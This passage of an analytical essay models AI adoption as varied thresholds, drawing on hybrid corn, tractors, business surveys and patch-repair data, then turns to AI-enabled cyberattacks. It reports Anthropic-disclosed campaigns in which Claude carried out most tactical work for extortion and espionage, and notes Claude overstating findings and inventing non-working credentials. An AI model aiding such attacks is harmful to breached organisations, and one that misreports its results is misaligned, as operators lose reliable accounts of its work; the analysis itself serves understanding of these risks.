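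In the 2009 published version of the paper, Young illustrated the approach with a survey on hybrid corn, the classic test case. The sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross had asked 259 farmers in two Iowa communities when they first planted the new seed. About 10% had done so by 1933, 40% by 1936 and all but two by 1941.

These three figures are enough for a rough version of the test. The average of Young's ratio over any period is the change in ln(p/(1 − p)) divided by the number of years. The average was 0.60 a year from 1933 to 1936 and 1.05 a year from 1936 to 1941. The ratio rose, but it should have fallen if the farmers had adopted only by contagion, even at widely different rates. The second average is sensitive to the number of farmers who had not adopted by 1941, but it would still be 0.72 if there had been ten instead of two.

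Learning passes the test because a farmer who watches the neighbours' harvests has more evidence every year, and that evidence can persuade people faster and faster. But Griliches found very strong acceleration in the early phases, where Young's basic learning model predicts a slowdown. Young argues that learning need not slow down at first when farmers see results only once a year, at harvest.

Differences in Iowa farmers' thresholds could also explain how hybrid corn spread. If those thresholds followed a bell curve, the seed's advantage must have grown about one and a half times as fast after 1936 as in the three years before. It may have done so because newer varieties gave better yields, which Sutch, in *Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, credits with the continuation and acceleration of adoption. In that case, the farmers who waited could have been right to wait, because the early seed was not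 yet profitable on their land.

The test is lopsided, however. It can count against contagion but never against thresholds. Suppose that people buy once the price falls below the most they are willing to pay. If π(t) is the price at time t, and R(π) is the share of people unwilling to pay that much, the adoption curve is

p(t) = 1 − R(π(t))

Young points out that little can be said about the shape of the adoption curve without knowing both how the price changes over time and how people differ. Some combination of the two will reproduce any rising curve, S-shaped or not. So if a model with varied thresholds fits the curve for tractors or hybrid corn, that is not evidence that thresholds vary, and the same would be true of a curve of AI use.

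### Spread or speed

Even if thresholds did drive the adoption of tractors, the adoption curve would not be enough to determine how much farms varied, because a long transition can result from either wide variation among farms or slow improvement in tractors.

Tractors improved very slowly by the standards of AI. Their quality roughly doubled over the transition, and rising wages added to their advantage over horses. If the tractor became two to four times as good a bargain in those 29 years, then the farms at the 10% and 90% points of adoption were only one or two doublings apart. With capability doubling every six months, the same transition would have taken six to twelve months. This is not a forecast, because a doubling in the value of a tractor is not equivalent to a doubling in the length of the tasks that an AI system can do. But it suggests that the transition took three decades largely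 because tractors improved slowly, so its length is not good evidence for the sceptical argument about AI.

Hybrid corn spread faster. Manuelli and Seshadri calculate from Griliches's estimates that it took between 4 and 12 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption. The country as a whole started later than Iowa. Brock and Durlauf (2009), in *Adoption Curves and Social Interactions*, note that hybrid seed covered only 0.1% of American corn acreage in 1933, when a tenth of the farmers in Ryan and Gross's two Iowa communities had already tried it. Farmers could try the seed without planting all their land with it, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that places started at different times.

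### Who adopts, and in what order

Records of individual adopters are better evidence about thresholds than any total adoption figure. If thresholds matter, the people for whom a technology pays best should adopt it first. The farms that kept horses longest fit this prediction well. Csorba found that the South Atlantic and East South Central states' share of the country's horses and mules rose from 17% in 1920 to more than 38% in 1958. Labour was cheap there, and many farms had only a few acres of cotton or tobacco, too little to justify a tractor and its implements. David's break-even formula predicts that such farms would switch last.

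The order of adoption can also show when thresholds depend on one another. In Brock and Durlauf's model, a technology becomes more profitable as more people use it. This can produce a sudden jump in adoption with no outside cause, or a reversal in which people who seem to have more to gain adopt later than people who seem to have less. Either pattern would be evidence that adopters influence one another, and so evidence against the premise that crossing one threshold doesn't change the others. Brock and Durlauf caution that adopters can influence one another without producing either pattern, and that each pattern is convincing evidence only under further assumptions about how people adopt.

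*Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption* (2009) estimates how much individual farmers in developing countries would gain from hybrid maize, and finds that the group with the highest gross returns does not use it. Poor infrastructure makes the seed expensive for these farmers to obtain. Their decision makes sense once the estimates include that cost, though it looks like a reversal of the expected order of adoption when judged by yields alone. Because poor roads were what kept their thresholds high, better roads could lead many of them to adopt at around the same time, even without any improvement in the maize.

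## Differences in AI adoption across firms, regions and uses

For tractors and hybrid corn, economists had to infer differences in thresholds from completed adoption curves. AI is still spreading, and surveys record which firms, workers and countries use it and which do not yet. These surveys are better evidence of differences in thresholds, although they measure several different things. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think AI's economic effects will take decades, give the best-known reasons to expect large differences.

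### Why adoption might be slow and uneven

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language model, and innovation turns methods into products. Adoption happens when one person, team or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption spreads, and it may require new laws or changes to how firms are structured. They see speed limits at every stage, but they base their case for slow effects on the last three.

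Product developers often have to learn from real-world use. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could scale up each round. Much of what organisations know is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the loop in every sector, or even every company.

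After that, even if the product is free and available to everyone at once, people have to change their routines and learn what it gets wrong. Organisations take even longer to adapt. Paul David, who studied the reapers, also studied electricity, and found that it barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station opened. The gains came when factory owners redesigned whole plants around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

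Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be most limited where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most of these use simple statistical models that are decades old, and none uses the transformer, the design behind today's language models. One reason for caution is that complex models fail in ways that testers miss. A sepsis prediction tool from the hospital software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which usually meant that someone had already spotted the infection.

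These limits make adoption more gradual only if they hold some adopters back more than others. An extra five years for every adopter would start the curve five years later and leave it just as steep, but adoption spreads out if a hospital needs ten years and a marketing agency needs one. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that limits are much stricter in safety-critical work is therefore more useful to the sceptic than their general claim that institutions are slow.

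By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues were treating the bottlenecks as problems to fix. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. In medicine, they accept that clinical trials may limit progress more than drug discovery does, but ask what stops regulators from relying more on tests in computer simulations. The forecast of slow change therefore depends partly on the bottlenecks staying in place. If reformers remove the worst ones, the slowest adopters catch up with the rest and the transition gets shorter.

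### Which firms and countries use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. It draws on a sample of 1.2 million and receives about 20,000 answers each time, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note published by the Federal Reserve. The share of firms that had used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to figures the consultancy Kent Applied collects in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

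These figures depend heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. Measured use rose from 3.7% to about 10% in two years under that wording, then jumped to about 18% when the Bureau broadened the question (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). A second change in wording has had less effect. Following an executive order, the Bureau now asks firms about "Super Intelligence", which Willison (2026) calls absurd in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Measured use was 24.2% and 25.0% in the first two surveys with the new term.

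Willison also averages the Census results by firm size, six surveys at a time. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) is the latest official comparison of sectors. Microsoft publishes the broadest international figures, which cover 147 economies according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the quarter. The worldwide share rose from 17.8% to 18.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to a summary by the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026). IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives the split between the richer Global North and the poorer Global South.

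| Groups compared | Higher group | Lower group | Time for the lower group to reach the higher group's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms by size, October 2026 | 250 or more employees: 40.7% | 5–9 employees: 21.1% | About 2 years |
| US firms by sector, May 2026 | Information: 39.7% | Retail: about 14% | About 3 years |
| World regions, second quarter of 2026 | Global North: 28.8% | Global South: 16.2% | About 3 years |

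The last column is a rough projection. For firms, it assumes that thresholds follow a bell curve and that the lower group moves along it as fast as US firms overall have since November 2025. For regions, it assumes that adoption rises by one percentage point a quarter, the latest worldwide rate.

All three gaps are moderate, and some are growing. Between December 2025 and May 2026, AI use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. The gap between North and South also widened. The groups that are behind may still catch up. If two groups follow the same S-curve three years apart, the gap between them grows until the leaders are well past the steep part, and then closes.

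Firm size is probably weaker evidence about thresholds than the table suggests. Allen points out that a firm with many employees can more easily answer "yes" even if AI matters less to its business. Adoption also doesn't always rise with size. In October it was 23.3% among firms with one to four employees, higher than among those with five to nineteen. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which uses payment records from the company Ramp, finds that industry matters much more than size.

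Ramp's overall figure is much higher than the Census Bureau's. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 businesses that use Ramp, which are not a random sample of American firms. It also leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software.

Estimates differ even more on the share of people who work at firms that use AI. A Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives in November 2025 put it at 78%. Allen attributes much of the difference from the Census figure of 18% to large firms, which are few but employ most people. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, weights the Bureau's data by employment and gets only 32%. Most of the difference must therefore have another cause, perhaps how executives understand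 the question or pressure on them to say they use AI.

Adoption rates for health care combine uses with very different risks. In early October, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, three points more than businesses in general. In Ramp's data, however, the sector ranks below manufacturing and retail. Health care staff also reported less use of AI at work than other people did in a March 2026 Census survey of workers, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (2026). A clinic that drafts its letters with AI counts as an adopter whether or not it would use AI for diagnosis, so these figures can neither confirm nor refute Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that safety slows AI adoption in dangerous work.

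AI adoption also differs between countries for reasons that better models would not remove. The World Bank, in *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, lists weak electricity supplies, poor connectivity and a lack of skills among the constraints on poorer regions. A village without reliable power will not adopt AI just because a model's time horizon doubles. Such places make global adoption more gradual, but when they adopt AI depends on improvements in infrastructure and education.

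### Any use and hours of use

Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* reports on a representative survey of American adults aged 18 to 64. In August 2026, 60.8% of them used generative AI for some purpose, and 40.5% of those with jobs used it at work, but only 5.3% of all working hours involved it. Two years earlier, 40% of adults used it, and between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours involved it. Narayanan and Kapoor cited those earlier figures as a reason not to take headline adoption rates at face value.

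*Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the share of workers using generative AI at work rose from 40.7% in November 2025 to 45.2% in May 2026, when it took up 6.3% of hours. By August the share had fallen back to about its November level, which may be due to sampling error or a summer lull. Either way, so little net change over nine months doesn't look like an economy in sudden transition.

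The effects on firms have been smaller than the adoption rates might suggest. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In that survey, 69% of firms used AI, but executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. In the Census survey, 95.7% of firms said that AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

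*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms using AI had brought it into three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. A firm is therefore better thought of as having a separate threshold for each possible use of AI, and most adopters have crossed only the lowest ones. This makes the aggregate effect more gradual than the number of adopters implies. It also leaves many unadopted uses inside firms that already have access to AI, so adoption could speed up even if no new firms start using it.

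### The sudden uptake of coding agents

Programmers took up AI agents quickly in late 2025. In a METR trial early that year, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools. By the end of the year, many programmers were handing whole tasks to coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs on their own. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in January 2026 that the share of his coding done with agents had risen from about 20% in November to 80% in December. Anthropic said that annualised revenue from its agent, Claude Code, reached $1 billion in November 2025 and passed $2.5 billion by February 2026.

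This is one of the fastest changes in how a profession works, but overall adoption rates barely show it. In Ramp's data, the share of firms paying Anthropic began rising much faster in early 2026, while the share paying for any AI product kept rising steadily, presumably because many of Anthropic's new customers were already paying a competitor.

The episode weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments. They are right that a model's availability is not the same as its use, but a programmer who already has a subscription, an approved account and the habit of asking AI for help has completed most of the slow steps of adoption. When a better model arrives, the remaining change may take an afternoon. As more people reach that position, a single release can affect more of them at once.

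Near-daily use may show the same process in the wider public. Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reports that the share of adults who used AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, according to polling by Epoch AI and Ipsos. If adoption follows a bell curve, near-daily use would grow from 10% to 90% in about two years at that pace. The same calculation for the share of US firms that use AI at all gives about nine years, or seven at the faster pace since April. Five months of polling is not much to extrapolate from, but frequent use seems to be growing much faster than first use.

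Agents may also shorten the slow stages of adoption, since they can connect a model to a company's old databases or write software that used to require a consultant. Suppose that adopters differ in two independent ways, how hard their tasks are for AI and how hard AI is to install, and that each contributes a spread of two doublings of capability. The combined spread is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 doublings, and the transition takes 43 months if capability doubles every six months. If agents made installation equally easy for everyone, the transition would still take 31 months, because the differences between tasks would remain. Agents also can't grant a hospital regulatory approval or accept liability for its mistakes.

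### Is software a special case?

Programmers can arguably adopt AI more easily than most workers. Their work is already text on a computer, they can try a new tool without asking many people, they can often test within seconds whether a program works, and they can usually undo mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their evaluations, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced.

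Data on individual tasks suggest that other kinds of work are not following software closely in adopting AI. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that the share of workers who use AI is at least 20% in more than 80% of occupations, but reaches 50% for fewer than 3% of job tasks. If other work were close behind software, AI should have become routine for more tasks.

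But scientists have also adopted generative AI quickly. According to Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, the share of American scientists' working hours that involved generative AI rose from 3.2% in the third quarter of 2025 to 12.7% in the first quarter of 2026, then fell to 10.1% in the second. These figures are noisy because a national survey includes few scientists. Many scientists also write code, so coding agents may account for some of this increase too.

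Software looks more like an early case than a unique one. Accountants, analysts and many lawyers also work with text and numbers on computers, though they have fewer automatic checks on the result. If AI became reliable enough for most such work at about the same time, the thresholds for a large part of the economy would fall close together. Construction, transport and agriculture, which the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* lists among the slowest sectors, could follow much later. The national transition could then take many years but still be very abrupt for office workers.

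### How wide the differences are

The Census figures allow a rough estimate of how widely thresholds vary. Average use among US firms rose from 17.9% in the six surveys up to late January 2026 to 23.3% in the six up to early October. If thresholds follow a bell curve, this rise equals about a fifth of a standard deviation in just over eight months. If AI's time horizon doubled every 3.5 to 7 months in that period, the standard deviation would be about 6 to 12 doublings. The thousandfold range of time horizons considered earlier would imply a standard deviation of only about four doublings.

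The estimate is probably too high, because it treats every cause of delay as a difference in thresholds. A shopkeeper who would profit from AI today but has never tried it looks the same in the data as one for whom AI is not yet good enough. Many people may be like the first shopkeeper. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds substantial variation in AI use among workers doing very similar work, and measures of how suitable a job is for AI explain only some of the variation between occupations. Workers with the same tasks may differ in skill or in what their managers allow, but some may simply not have tried AI yet.

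Firms' thresholds differ more within sectors than between them. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the average retailer's threshold is about 0.8 within-sector standard deviations above the average information firm's. Most of the variation among firms would therefore remain even if AI became equally suitable for every sector.

For economic effects, the evidence therefore supports the premise that thresholds differ widely. Firms, workers and countries differ by years in when they adopt AI at all, and no plausible correction to the measurements would narrow those gaps to a few months. The evidence is weaker on how heavily they use it, which matters more for jobs and output. Coding agents went from an aid of doubtful value to a daily tool in about a year among people whom surveys had long counted as adopters.

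These surveys also cover only people who decide whether AI is worth using in their own work. A retailer's slowness to adopt AI does not protect it from criminals who use AI.

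## Why attacks need not follow adoption curves

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations change slowly, but they don't apply this reasoning to crime and sabotage. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on resilience, a system's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it.

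### Adopters, attackers and targets

The argument from varied thresholds tends to treat adopters, attackers and targets as one population. Adopters choose to use AI because they expect to gain from it, and attackers choose to misuse it. Targets make no such choice, and a firm can become one without having heard of the tool used to breach it. The village flood example has no counterpart to the attacker, who can choose which targets to hit and wait until they are unguarded.

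An adoption curve is a poor guide to attacks, even if it describes attackers correctly, because it tracks a whole population, while a target falls to the first capable attacker who tries it. Suppose that 1,000 criminal groups each take three years on average to master a new AI tool, with the same chance of succeeding on any given day. Adoption would take almost seven years to rise from 10% to 90%, but the first group would be ready after about a day. The harm that group could do would depend on how many targets it could reach.

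Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism about defence comes partly from history. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws at a scale no human can match. Defenders made better use of them than attackers did, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions were not painless, since 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines when malicious programs first spread across the internet. They expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk, because many are already poorly defended.

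Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience is in tension with their case for slow adoption. A hospital has to adopt defences too, with the same budgets, approvals and old computers that delay its other uses of AI. Defenders mostly cannot skip this process as attackers do. The best reply is that some defences need no action from the target. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point to email filters and browser protections, which one supplier can improve for millions of users. For other defences, they want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing at places that cannot afford it, though they concede that the US government has a poor record on such work.

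Attackers escape slow adoption only where a computer is all they need. Someone planning a biological attack still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and acquire practical skills. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend strengthening the controls on those steps now. Most of the evidence on AI-enabled attacks comes from computer crime and espionage, where there are few such physical obstacles.

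### What makes a target worth attacking

Targets differ in how good their security is, how quickly they repair known flaws and how much an attacker stands to gain. The gain matters because most criminals attack for money. If an attempt costs k, succeeds with probability p and brings in V, it pays only when

V > k/p

An attacker's break-even point has the same form as the break-even farm size for the reaper. If an attempt takes $10,000 of skilled labour and works one time in ten, only targets worth more than $100,000 to the attacker are worth attacking. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $500 and the success rate stays the same, that threshold drops to $5,000. A dental practice can therefore become worth attacking even though its defences have not changed.

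Targets vary enormously in value, so a gradual fall in the cost of attacks would bring them within reach one group after another. This smoothing depends on the cost falling gradually. The twentyfold drop in the example is a little over four halvings, and a single new tool could deliver several of them. The formula is also of little use for predicting the actions of spies or saboteurs, who may attack a target with no monetary value.

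### How long known flaws stay open

The best data on how targets differ come from the repair of software flaws. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public list of flaws that attackers are known to be using. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* follows more than a billion instances of these flaws, each on a single machine, at over 10,000 organisations. Qualys sells automated repair and has an interest in showing that manual repair fails, but Verizon used the same analysis in its annual report on data breaches. These are the shares of instances still open after CISA listed the flaw:

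| Days after listing | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 5.1% | 9.0% |

Interpolating between these points puts the 2025 median at about 17 days. If every instance had the same chance of repair each day, a median of 17 days would leave about 2% open after three months. The real figure was 21%, because the pool mixes quick and slow repairs, as Young's mixes quick and slow adopters. Organisations closed about 20% of the remaining instances each week between the first and fourth weeks, but only about 0.6% a week by the last twelve weeks of the year. Qualys blames old systems, unclear ownership and restrictions on when staff may make changes.

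Organisations also differ greatly. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 2*, an older study, found that some firms fixed half of their flaws within a month and others took nearly a year. *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 3* covered nearly 300 organisations and found a median repair time of 100 days, with a quarter of flaws still open after a year. Both studies included flaws outside CISA's list, so the faster repairs in the Qualys data do not show that organisations have improved.

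A curve for whole organisations would probably look worse than the curve for machines, because an attacker may need only one way in. If a company has 20 affected machines and each has an independent 9% chance of being open after a year, the chance that at least one is open is 85%. The actual figure is lower because the chances are not independent: a company that neglects one machine tends to neglect others.

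Because some machines are repaired late, criminals can keep exploiting a flaw long after a fix is available, which spreads the harm over many months. But the repair curve shows when machines stop being vulnerable, which is nearly the opposite of a threshold distribution. On the day CISA lists a flaw, about 86% of the affected machines are open to anyone who knows how to exploit it, regardless of how soon each will be repaired.

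The attacker's speed therefore determines both how many targets are compromised and how spread out the losses are. In the 2025 data, an attacker who tried each machine once, at an even pace over a year, would find an open flaw in about 19% of attempts. If the attacker tried the same machines over a week instead, that share would rise to about 77%.

Attackers often exploit flaws before defenders can patch them. Qualys cites an estimate by Google's threat analysts that attackers first used the flaws exploited in 2025 an average of seven days before a patch was available. Of 52 prominent flaws with complete histories, attackers had used half before the public knew about them, though Qualys cautions that this sample may lean towards high-profile cases.

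Repair also got slower overall between 2024 and 2025, even though the median time from detecting a flaw to fixing it stayed at nine days for flaws that organisations did fix. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, attributes the slowdown to a 78% rise in the number of instances. If AI finds flaws faster than organisations can install repairs, the tail could grow even when defenders are the ones finding them.

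### Help for novices and help for experts

Attackers differ in skill, resources and intent, and AI can help some of them more than others. Experts can already breach weakly defended organisations, so a tool that makes novices competent brings no new target within reach. But experts are few and have more rewarding targets than village schools. Suppose 100 experts can each attack 20 organisations a year, or 2,000 in all. If AI makes 10,000 novices able to breach poorly defended organisations at the same rate, the total rises to about 200,000 attacks a year, nearly all of them against organisations at the weak end of the threshold distribution.

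AI help for experts can put banks, defence ministries and other well-guarded targets within an attacker's reach for the first time, so the early losses may be few but large. If novices gained first and experts later, harm would spread from the weakest targets to the strongest, and the small early losses might give the strong targets some warning. If one model helps both groups at once, weak and strong targets come under pressure at the same time.

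There is fairly good evidence that AI helps novices. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal who sold ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The criminal charged $400 to $1,200 a copy and apparently could not have written the ransomware without Claude. CyberScoop's summary of Anthropic's 2026 cases mentions two Chinese undergraduates whose automated system found more than a dozen potential new flaws in a month.

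Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The least skilled users used about 16 distinct techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports a correlation of only 0.28 between a user's technical skill and the rest of the risk score, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

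These numbers show that novices now attempt much of what experts attempt, but a count of techniques does not measure how often the attempts work. The sample leaves out attackers who escaped detection, and the best attackers are presumably over-represented in that group. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may also explain part of the rise in risk.

Experts seem to gain more from the strongest models. Early users said in Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (May 2026) that these systems still needed skilled people to direct them and check their results. Anthropic made a stronger claim a few months later in a heading of *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026): "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Both can be true if skill still improves the results but is no longer needed to take part.

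Intent matters most for the worst harms. Very few people want to cause mass destruction, and until now most of them have lacked the means. If one person in a million wants to, and this desire is unrelated to skill, then when only 10,000 people can carry out an attack, probably none of them will be willing. If AI raises the number of capable people to ten million, the expected number who are willing grows a thousandfold, to about ten, even if nobody's motives change.

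### What AI-assisted campaigns achieved

In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that one criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. The campaign affected at least 17 organisations within about a month, including health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The Japan Times (2025) reported ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000. The case shows what one person could do with AI, but we can't tell from it how many targets would have resisted, because Anthropic did not publish how many organisations the criminal tried and failed to breach.

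The November disclosure is more informative because it includes failures. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group targeted roughly 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work and handled several targets at once. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. If that means four or five, the group broke into about 15% of its targets.

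The same tool, in the same weeks, got into some organisations and apparently not into most. This is evidence that thresholds vary, but it is weakened by the fact that the targets' defences were not the only obstacle. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented login details that did not work. Anthropic also cut the campaign short by banning the accounts as it identified them during ten days of investigation. A better model or a longer campaign might have breached some of the 25 or so organisations that apparently held.

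According to Anthropic, the operating model of the November campaign had spread by September 2026 to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. That took at most ten months, whereas some firms adopt AI years after others. The report describes a suspected Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations and stole email from at least eight. Among the cases with published counts, only those in which criminals breached a supplier holding its customers' data had hundreds or thousands of victims.

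Anthropic sees only how its own models are used, and it publishes its most notable cases. Verizon's breach data are broader but older. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the latest report covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted flaw finding. CGTN (2026) reports that Verizon found that AI in that period mainly automated techniques defenders already knew how to detect, and warned that this finding might already be obsolete. The record up to late 2025 therefore looks more like a gradual rise than a sudden one. It includes no attack with the strongest models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos or Fable models up to August 2026.

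### Mythos Preview and staggered access

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and kept it from the public because of its hacking ability. Selected organisations got access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this differential access, which means defenders get a capability before others do.

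Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding flaws from writing exploits (the code that takes advantage of a flaw). It combines about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI notes that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts at one of these simulations, while every other model failed all ten.

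The gain in finding flaws is harder to judge. Serious flaws on public record at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software that its maintainers had already examined with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's practical advantage may be that it raises fewer false alarms and identifies more accurately which flaws are serious.

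A seven-month jump is large, but it would not by itself cross most of the thresholds in a varied population. In the earlier illustration, where thresholds have a spread of two doublings and capability doubles every six months, such a jump crosses at most 23% of the thresholds at once. A 13-month jump, at the top of Epoch AI's range, crosses at most 41%. A jump reaches these maximums only if it lands in the middle of the distribution.

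Project Glasswing can be understood as an attempt to spread thresholds out. Without it, attackers and defenders would get the model on the same day. The project lets participants raise their own thresholds before attackers have the capability, and their customers benefit once they install the repairs. The value of the head start therefore depends on how quickly the slowest organisations install repairs. If organisations repaired these flaws at the 2025 pace, a lead of three months would leave 21% of affected machines vulnerable, six months 13% and a year 9%. These figures may be optimistic, because the 2025 pace is for flaws that a government agency had publicly flagged as under attack, and because the programme adds to the number of repairs that organisations have to install.

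Restricting access to a model may delay the wide availability of its abilities by only about three months. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier, partly because of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a joint warning. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets the warning as an admission that governments can no longer limit these abilities to benign users. Epoch AI expects that wide availability would force organisations to repair flaws much faster or suffer many more successful attacks.

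Staggered access also does least for the targets that need it most. The first participants were mainly large technology companies, whose defences were already strong. Raising their thresholds further widens the overall distribution and so makes the total harm more gradual, but a rural clinic is no harder to breach until repairs reach it. Kapoor and Narayanan's proposal to help schools and hospitals would instead lift the lowest thresholds towards the rest. This would narrow the spread and could make the eventual transition steeper, but later. A wide spread sometimes only reflects many defenceless targets, so narrowing it this way would still be the better policy for the clinic.

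### Resistance and delay

Much of the variation in when past victims were attacked had little to do with their defences. Suppose that 10,000 clinics have equally weak security. Ten criminal teams that each need a week per clinic would take 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, to breach them all. A chart of total breaches would rise gradually over that time, as it might if the clinics differed widely in the capability needed to breach them. If an AI system can make 1,000 attempts at once and each takes a day, it would breach all the clinics in ten days.

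A target may have escaped harm because it can resist a capable attacker or because no capable attacker has tried it yet. A bank that could withstand such an attack today could also withstand attacks by many copies of the same system, provided that more attempts don't improve the odds. If a clinic would be breached today, it has been protected only by the delay before someone attacks it. That delay was real protection while attackers were short of labour, but it adds nothing to the spread of thresholds and disappears when labour becomes cheap.

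Obscurity has often delayed attacks. Unusual or outdated systems used to be safer than their design warranted because few criminals would take the trouble to learn how they worked. Anthropic argues in its September 2026 report that this protection has gone, since AI makes unfamiliar systems easy to understand. If so, some of the differences defenders could see among systems protected them only while attackers found them unfamiliar.

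The November 2025 campaign appears to have left little work for humans. Anthropic's typical times for two stages of the operation total 3 to 10 hours of work by Claude and 7 to 30 minutes by a human operator. At those rates, one person could supervise those stages for 16 to 68 targets in an eight-hour day. The group attempted only about 30 targets in the campaign, so something other than supervision time limited it, perhaps the work of choosing targets and using what it stole.

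Several things still limit parallel attacks. Somebody has to negotiate each ransom and launder the money. Attacking thousands of organisations at once is also conspicuous, and Anthropic detected the November campaign because of its sustained activity. A developer can then close the attacker's accounts, but not if the attacker is running an open-weight model on their own computers. Defenders who notice a wave of attacks still need days or weeks to install a fix.

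An attacker can also choose to wait. Targets may become breachable one by one over years without anyone attacking them, and an attacker who then tries every target in the same week breaches all the vulnerable ones at once. Criminals have good reasons not to wait, because a rival may get to the victim first or the victim may fix the flaw. A government preparing for war has more reason to hold back, because an attack on one power company in peacetime would alert all the others.

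## Thresholds that change when others are crossed

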